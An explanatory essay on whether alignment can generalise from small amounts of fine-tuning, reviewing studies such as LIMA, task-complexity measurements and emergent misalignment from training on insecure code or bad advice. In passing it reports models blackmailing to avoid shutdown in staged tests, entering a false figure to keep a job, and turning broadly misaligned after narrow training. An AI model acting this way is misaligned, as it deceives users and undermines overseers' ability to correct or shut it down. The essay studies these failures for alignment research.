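# Can abilities learned in pretraining let alignment generalise from little supervision?

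## What does it mean to draw on a capability learned in pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text and gives the model most of its abilities. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code or operates software. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and for language models most of that effort goes into these later stages.

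Alignment training draws on a capability from pretraining if it changes when and how the model uses that capability, without having to teach it. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of French text can already process French, so to answer questions in French it may only need to learn that a question calls for an answer. The hope is that values work the same way. Pretraining text contains many promises, betrayals, kindnesses and arguments about right and wrong, so a few well-chosen examples might be enough to produce decent behaviour, even in situations that no example covered.

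### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives the start of a document and predicts what comes next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. Nobody labels any of the text as useful or good, but predicting it accurately can still require substantial abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs something like the procedure for long multiplication. The resulting base model continues text, which is different from helping a user. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

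Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest form, people write examples of the behaviour they want. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do this for GPT-3, then OpenAI's main base model. Given a prompt such as "Write a story about a wise frog", a contractor would write the story, and the model would train on the prompt and story together.

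Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so a further step collects preference labels. A contractor might read several machine-written summaries of a news article about parrots and rank them from best to worst. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a number *r* that reflects such rankings. For each pair of responses, Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

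−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model is thus an estimate of the labellers' opinions, and developers can apply it to responses that no labeller ever saw.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses those scores to train the model. The model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted far from its fine-tuned starting point, to stop it from over-fitting to the reward model's quirks. For a programming task, a developer can instead run the code and reward the model if the tests pass, so the score doesn't have to come from human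 opinion.

Current pipelines keep this order and add stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Between pretraining and fine-tuning, these models go through midtraining, in which they read a chosen set of documents. Preference tuning and RL come after fine-tuning. "Post-training" usually means everything from fine-tuning onwards.

### Capability and disposition

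A capability is something a model can do when it tries, whereas a disposition is something it tends to do. Pretraining gives a model many capabilities without settling its dispositions, because a good predictor has to continue the words of honest and dishonest people equally well. Marks and colleagues show a base model completing a story in which Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David sends a lukewarm reference and spoils her chances. Writing this takes some grasp of friendship, ambition and betrayal, which the model could use equally well to write a David who behaves honourably. Its ability to write both versions is little evidence of which one it will resemble when it acts for a user.

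*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what several open models judge to be right with what they do. Each of its 248 scenarios has two versions. In one, the model reads about a person and picks the option that person should choose. In the other, the model plays that person and acts. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and entering a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for Dana's job. When the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant read about Dana, it reliably favoured entering the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In one out of five scenarios that passed the study's screening, the assistant usually took the action it had judged wrong.

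Some of this gap may come from the set-up. The model reasoned in writing before giving its judgement, but had to act by producing a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. The set-up less easily explains a difference between two models that Meta and Ai2 post-trained from the same Llama 3.1 base weights, each using its own recipe. Meta's model showed the gap, and Ai2's showed none that the test could detect. Since the two models share their pretraining, their difference in conduct must come from what happened afterwards.

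Asking a model about its values, even with a standard questionnaire, seems to be a weak guide to what it will do. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built multiple-choice dilemmas from Reddit posts asking for advice. Four leading models could pick out the action that expressed a named value 88.7% of the time. Yet across ten models, the values a model endorsed on a standard psychological questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values in its choices. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so the mismatch is not unique to models, and giving inconsistent career advice is not misconduct. But a much more capable model showed the same split when the potential harm was serious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often continued a simulated cyberattack that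 it described, when asked separately, as harmful to real people. They suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not among the training examples. Suppose a learner driver has practised only in one town, in summer, with an instructor in the passenger seat. Another street in the same town is in-distribution, because it differs from the practice only in detail. An icy mountain road is out-of-distribution, because it differs in kind. The first drive alone is also out-of-distribution. Skill can carry over to a new situation like this without good conduct carrying over too. The learner can handle the car as well as before, but may not keep to the speed limit without the instructor there.

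For language models the boundary is blurry, because an input can be very rare in the fine-tuning data but plentiful in the pretraining data. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a family of assistants that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of its instruction data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher. Code was also a tiny minority of the data. InstructGPT nonetheless followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. When asked the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 produced a row of multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list in prose, though not quite correctly.

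GPT-3 already had the underlying abilities. It could do such tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the code question about half the time. This suggests that the French and programming abilities came from pretraining, while the mostly English labels taught the more general skill of following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues cautiously concluded that alignment methods could sometimes produce the desired behaviour on inputs that people had not directly supervised.

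This evidence is weaker than its reputation might suggest. The researchers chose prompts to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not select among the outputs, and they did not measure how often it occurred. The model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The training data included a few prompts in at least 20 other languages, and the researchers did not train a comparison model without them. The version in the examples also kept training on ordinary pretraining text during RL to protect its existing skills, which may have helped. The behaviour that carried over was instruction following, which is narrower than behaving well. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size.

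Later researchers have measured transfer between languages. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes experiments by Dang and colleagues in which preference training on English alone improved results in other languages by up to 7%. Training on several languages raised win rates by as much as 19% in languages outside the training set. Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained to reason through RL on German problems beat one given supervised fine-tuning on German by 11.7 points in Swedish and 34.7 points in Chinese. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a larger study of RL, found strong transfer overall but weaker transfer to languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself helped more. Comparatively little text exists in those languages, so the pattern fits the idea that later training can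 only draw on what pretraining has already supplied. However, these RL results concern reasoning skill and aren't direct evidence about conduct.

### Why labelled behaviour is a bottleneck

Developers have to rely on generalisation because they lack the money and expertise to label good behaviour in every situation that matters. Ouyang and colleagues had tens of thousands of prompts to cover, and to save money they had only one contractor label most comparisons. They wrote that having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be "prohibitively expensive". They also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed knowledge the contractors did not have.

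The labels developers do get are noisy. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the label on a close comparison depends partly on who made it. Sensible instructions can also have unintended effects. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT declined to predict what a fast cannonball would do to a pumpkin because they had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. Replacing people with a reward model does not remove the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried using one to select training examples about ethical dilemmas. This worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had resisted temptation, probably because the reward model was inaccurate on such cases.

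Even perfect labels would leave some situations uncovered. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few of its training prompts contained a false premise, so the model had not learned to challenge one. The gap was more serious in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose training in good conduct was nearly all chat without tool use. In staged tests where a model worked on its own with access to company email, it sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the missing coverage, and note that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave.

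### Three separate claims

Optimism about aligning models with little supervision tends to run together three claims:

- (a) The relevant knowledge is already in the model.
- (b) A little training is enough to make the model act on that knowledge.
- (c) The resulting behaviour holds in situations unlike those in the training.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) followed the internal representation of moral content through 25 stages of Olmo 3's training. The representation settled during pretraining, reaching a similarity of 0.999 with its final pretrained form on a scale where 1 means identical, and post-training reoriented it without teaching it afresh. By contrast, the closest pretraining precursor of the model's mechanism for refusing harmful requests had a similarity of only 0.155 with the finished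 version. This is good evidence for claim (a), at least in one model family, but the knowledge was present for a long time without producing the behaviour. Something else had to connect the two, and how much training that takes is a separate question.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the most careful measurements of how much training is needed. They tested the idea that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and that later training mostly selects how the model uses it. They found that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes surprisingly little information, which supports both (a) and (b) for the tasks they chose, namely mathematics, translation and instruction following. They describe a model as "adapted" to a task to avoid confusion with alignment in the safety sense.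 Their scores are also averages over inputs from the task itself, so a high score leaves claim (c) open.

Kutasov and colleagues found that (b) and (c) differ in practice. They generated thousands of ethical dilemmas resembling their own tests and trained Claude on them. Using about 10,000 examples in which the assistant simply avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%, so a modest amount of training can achieve little even on situations similar to the training data. Better examples reduced it so much further that a developer who looked only at these tests would have thought the problem nearly solved, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on broader audits that the training data did not resemble.

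A model's misbehaviour in a new situation also doesn't show that it is unable to recognise the right action. In Dana's case, Olmo 3 entered the false figure more often than not, even though it judged separately that doing so was wrong.

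## How little does it take to change what a pretrained model does?

Claim (b) is the easiest of the three to test, because you can give a base model a little training and see how much its behaviour changes. The best-known test is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples at a time when developers were using datasets of up to millions.

### A thousand examples

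Zhou and colleagues made LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples, without preference labels or RL. They picked 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 more themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

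Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with RL, in 65%. Those figures include ties. Without them, LIMA beat GPT-4 in 18% of cases and lost in 57%. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because Alpaca came from the same base model and had 52,000 training examples. LIMA won 53% of those comparisons and lost 26%. In a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved performance, but a sixteenfold increase in the number of training answers did not.

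LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it probably learned this in pretraining.

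Zhou and colleagues called their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, fine-tuning picks out one of the many kinds of text that the base model can already produce, so a rather small set of examples should be enough.

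The safety results were much weaker. Thirteen of the training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was less reliable when the bad intent was only implied. One user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

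### Changing a few weights, or none

Fine-tuning usually adjusts every weight in a model, but a popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to the model's large matrices. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, a correction of rank *r* has *r*(*m* + *n*) trainable numbers. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and its rank-1 correction has 8,192, or about 0.05% as many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say the trainable numbers usually total under 1% of a model's parameters, and they cite a 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues titled *Learning to reason in 13 parameters*.

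Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, changed how base models answered without changing their weights, by putting a fixed text in front of every question. The text described a helpful, honest assistant and then gave three sample questions with carefully styled answers. In one sample, a user asked for the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money, and the answer explained the ethical problem and suggested something constructive. The text was 1,011 tokens (words and word fragments) long. With it, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 on the researchers' own test, with GPT models as judges, while Mistral's official fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The safety score of the Llama 2 7B base model rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight.

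Lin and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned models by taking responses from Llama 2's chat version and checking, token by token, what the base model would have chosen next. The base model would have made the same first choice 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The researchers took this as strong evidence that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. For safety, that conclusion is too strong, because a "cannot" near the start of a reply may decide whether the user gets help with a crime. The base model also had help at each step, since it was continuing a response that the chat model had already begun.

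Prompting is a less complete substitute for fine-tuning than these scores suggested. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. The official fine-tuned model had a higher average score than the prompted base model in all nine pairs. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 out of 10 with the prompt, against 8.99 for the released GPT-4, and most of the gap came from the follow-up questions. Some of the original success also came from the settings for choosing each token. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions, close to its 7.00 with the full prompt.

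Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that a base model can learn to follow instructions from training on answers alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers with the questions removed. This model won 43.3% of comparisons with one trained on both questions and answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. It could already match answers to questions, but it didn't tend to produce answers of any kind. It gave the right answer a higher probability than a good answer to another question 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on both questions and answers.

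Training only on poems, or only on grade-school mathematics problems, also produced models that could write a recipe or a biography on request, with win rates of around 23%. Training on chess games did not. Hewitt and colleagues then tried three handwritten rules instead of training: make the end of the response gradually more likely, penalise repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. Combining these rules with the base model's predictions gave a win rate of 24.4%. A model that loses three comparisons in four is not a good assistant, but it clearly behaves differently from the base model. Some base models have instruction data in their pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the main experiments on an early Olmo model whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results.

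### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

If later training mostly selects among existing abilities, those abilities should still be visible inside the model afterwards. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they took a model that could count the occurrences of one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could then get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount, but this would fail on strings where the counts differed by any other amount.

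Jain and colleagues call a thin addition of this kind a wrapper. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, was often enough to remove the wrapper and bring back the old behaviour. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for something unrelated. Most of their evidence comes from toy models, with some support from models trained on simple children's stories, so fine-tuning may work differently in a large assistant.

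*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of models with about 8 billion parameters. To find where a model keeps a fact, the researchers gave it a false statement, such as "Seattle is in France", and replaced parts of its internal state with those from a true one, such as "Paris is in France". The places where this made the model judge the false statement true were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 for Llama 3.1. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also barely changed. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change, and the base model's version had little effect when transferred to the post-trained model. This matches the earlier finding in Olmo 3 that moral concepts settle during pretraining while the refusal mechanism mostly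 does not.

Refusal may be a late addition, and adding it can require changing only a model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only a correction to this layer in the Llama 2 base models, so that their predictions would imitate those of the official chat versions. The corrected models did as well as the chat models on tests of harmful requests and toxic text, but made only 58% of the chat models' gains in mathematics. In a problem about a bakery bill, the corrected model set out its working neatly and got all three subtotals right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

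Because safety training is shallow, it is easy to install and probably easy to remove. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety. When they attached their correction to a model that had lost its safety training, it restored 88% of the effect.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

By this point, researchers were using numbers of examples, numbers of parameters and prompt lengths to measure how little it takes to change a model, with no common unit. Critics and supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis also disagreed about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" meant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these terms with a single quantity, the length of a computer program.

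They define a task *T* by four things: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule *S* that scores an output for a given input. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, the distribution says how likely each problem is to come up, and *S* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program *P* is its average over inputs *x* from that distribution:

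score(*P*) = E[*S*(*x*, *P*(*x*))].

The complexity of the task at score *d* is the length of the shortest program that does at least that well:

*C*(*T*, *d*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *d* }.

Without outside help, a program that gets 90% of word problems right has to contain everything it needs to parse English and plan a solution, so it is presumably very long. Now let the program use a model's weights, *θ*, without counting them towards its length. The shortest program that reaches *d* under this rule has length *C*(*T*, *d* | *θ*), which can only be equal or smaller. The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

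*I*(*T*, *d*; *θ*) = *C*(*T*, *d*) − *C*(*T*, *d* | *θ*).

A model can't hold more information about a task than is needed to describe the model, plus a small constant. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks have a high *C*(*T*, *d*) but a low *C*(*T*, *d* | *θ*) when *θ* is a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly. Any program that reaches score *d* gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Proving that no shorter program works would require ruling out every shorter candidate, and no general method can tell which of those would eventually finish running. The bound on *C*(*T*, *d*) is especially poor, because it requires a good program that uses no pretrained model. Subtracting one loose upper bound from another gives little information about the true difference, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report only the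 complexity given the model.

They looked for three kinds of short program. The first contains a compressed set of training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the test questions. The second contains the weights of a LoRA correction, stored at 16 bits each, or fewer with a method that also learns how precisely to store them. The third contains a compressed prompt. A program's length includes its Python script but not standard software libraries.

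The size of the compressed examples depends on how well the model predicts them. A token to which the model gives probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. LIMA's training set has roughly 750,000 tokens, which take up 3 megabytes uncompressed at 4 bytes per token. If we assume for illustration that the base model typically gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4, each token takes 2 bits and the whole set compresses to 1.5 million bits, or about 188 kilobytes. At 1 bit per token it would be 94 kilobytes, and at 3 bits 281. The script adds less than half a kilobyte. For comparison, Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the main pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B at 23.7 terabytes, nearly 8 million times the size of LIMA's raw text.

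The programs they measured were often even smaller. Before adaptation, the three models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and over half of that length must be the script itself. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a photograph from a standard image dataset, brought it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. For instruction following, the models needed programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

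This also casts doubt on using Chen and colleagues' method to decide how deep an ability lies. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only Olmo 3's output layer on mathematics, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found. Training only the last layer may look like a minimal change, but it may not be the most compact way to add a skill, so its failure on mathematics doesn't show that mathematical skill takes a lot of new information.

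A short program can still take a lot of supervision to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. For mathematics, they trained every LoRA correction, however compact, on all 395,000 examples. LIMA's small training set also took a lot of human judgement, and Zhou and colleagues list the mental effort of writing such examples as the method's main limitation.

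### What post-training adds

The same measurements can show what changes between a base model and a finished assistant. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1% on the mathematics problems with any program Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave it. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, so pretraining had made the ability available. Reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores levelled off only when the program reached around 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all the model's weights, so the program was in effect a replacement model.

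After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little further difference. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider the drop in program length more important. On this account, an ability may be reachable in a base model but hard to elicit, and post-training allows a short prompt to elicit it.

Some of the drop may simply be because both models' post-training data included training problems for the two tasks. Post-training was also a large intervention. Olmo 3's used 45 billion tokens, about 60,000 times as many as LIMA's training set, although it had to prepare the model for many tasks at once.

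### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the original hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law,

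*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*),

where *b* is a constant for each model and task. If *b* were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. Mistakes of format largely disappeared after 100 examples, but mistakes of reasoning kept declining as the data grew.

They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. Preference comparisons like those that earned LIMA its reputation can evidently favour a well-presented wrong answer.

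Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes the target score *d*. A pretrained model may need very little information to reach 72% and far more to reach 95%, and their hypothesis covers only "relatively high" scores. This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since they decline to say how high a score or how short a program would count. For alignment, the target may have to be very high, and a short program is least likely to be enough for such a target.

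### Reliability and temptation

*MetaAI*, an early critique posted on an AI safety research forum, questions LIMA's safety results. It points out that LIMA's developers chose most of the test prompts themselves while building the model, and that they didn't give the same 30 prompts to any other assistant. Even without these problems, 24 safe responses out of 30 would be consistent with a true safe-response rate from about 63% to 90%. The critique also questions the main comparison, which is based on preferences. Developers use RL from human feedback largely to make harmful or false outputs rarer, but an assistant that abused one user in ten would win this comparison if its answers were otherwise slightly better, despite being worse overall.

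Later measurements support this. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on LIMA's data, its score for harmful responses rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the official chat model scored 1.00. Lin and colleagues' prompt, which has three examples, brought the score down to 1.29. The difference probably comes from the content of the supervision, since the amount clearly doesn't explain it. LIMA's data mostly teaches the model to help, with only 13 examples of when not to, whereas the prompt describes a responsible assistant and includes a harmful request as one of its three examples.

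The critic goes further, arguing that a small set of good examples can never rule out bad behaviour, because a deceptive character who behaves well until the right moment would have produced the same examples. One commenter objected that the hypothesis was never meant to rule anything out. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently", and that 80% might be sufficient for their purposes. Another commenter observed that even 99.7% could be alarmingly low if it meant the share of good responses. At that rate, if failures were independent, a model would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 requests.

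The tasks in these studies also provide little evidence about how a model acts when it could gain by behaving badly. The instruction-following test that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checks rules such as writing only in lower case or avoiding commas. A model can follow such rules perfectly and still enter a false waiting time to save its job, as Olmo 3 did when it played Dana.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' framework could in principle cover conduct, with situations as inputs, actions as outputs and a scoring rule for honesty. But someone would have to specify the distribution of situations, including unforeseen ones, and a high average score could hide rare but disastrous actions. Dishonest behaviour might also have a short program, since pretraining text contains plenty of it. They also suggest using the measure to ask how much easier a dangerous task becomes when a model is publicly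 released. A further difficulty is that a few examples may change behaviour well beyond the intended task, as when Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on poetry and it learned to write recipes too.

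## Why does narrow training change unrelated behaviour?

Learning to write recipes from poems is harmless, but narrow training can also have harmful effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, writing insecure code, began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with a reply that had a security hole. For example, a reply might paste a user's input straight into a database command, so that an attacker could type in their own commands, or give everyone on a computer permission to change a file. No reply mentioned the flaw. After fine-tuning on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering unrelated questions.

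The rate of misaligned answers varies with the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open coding model.

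Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code did not cause the problem, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it as material for a security course. Since the insecure code hardly differs with or without that request, the broad change seems to depend on what the reply suggests about its writer's intentions. Vulnerable code suggests sabotage when a customer wanted a working website, but not when a teacher requested it for a class.

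The evidence for this reading is good but not uniform. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter open model, the versions trained on insecure code gave bad answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained on the teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of what this reading predicts. The expected difference appeared only when Nadaf measured how far the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt got a clearer result with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. It cut the rate of broad misalignment in their model from 4.75% to zero.

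Insecure code is a rather weak trigger for misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Every dataset caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so bad data does more than undo safety training.

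RL produced the same spread in a reasoning model, even though RL only scores the model's answers and gives it no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They also describe work by Turner and colleagues, who found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA correction to a single matrix. One of Turner and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, so a general breakdown of the model is unlikely to explain the bad answers.

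These experiments are somewhat artificial, because most of the bad data came from other language models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned before fine-tuning.

### Old names for birds

The training data need not be harmful. In a later study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model took on a broadly nineteenth-century outlook. In one example given by Marks and colleagues, it said the US had 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was much weaker in open models.

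In another of these experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The training examples showed only the good character, so the evil behaviour must have come from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

### Persona features

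Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. Wang and colleagues suspected that the relevant concepts form during pretraining, so they trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested what each did by adding it to the model's internal state or subtracting it.

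Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on user prompts that give a model a role to play in order to get past its safeguards. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. Many of the other features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The reasoning model they had trained with RL sometimes named its new role explicitly, for instance as a "bad boy persona".

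The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Researchers have since found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) amplified individual features in four of these models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and found stories about villains and domination. This match is consistent with the features originating in pretraining, though it does not prove that the stories created them.

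Nadaf tested whether the effect depends on such a structure. He compared an ordinary assistant's internal states when the same words were attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one, and isolated a small set of directions that encode the difference. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, blocking the isolated directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The experiment shows that this structure matters to the training as a whole, but not that one can prevent broad misalignment while still teaching the narrow behaviour.

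### Undoing the damage

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing persona, a little further fine-tuning on good examples should weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs, then trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples by their count, only one ambiguous bad answer remained. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

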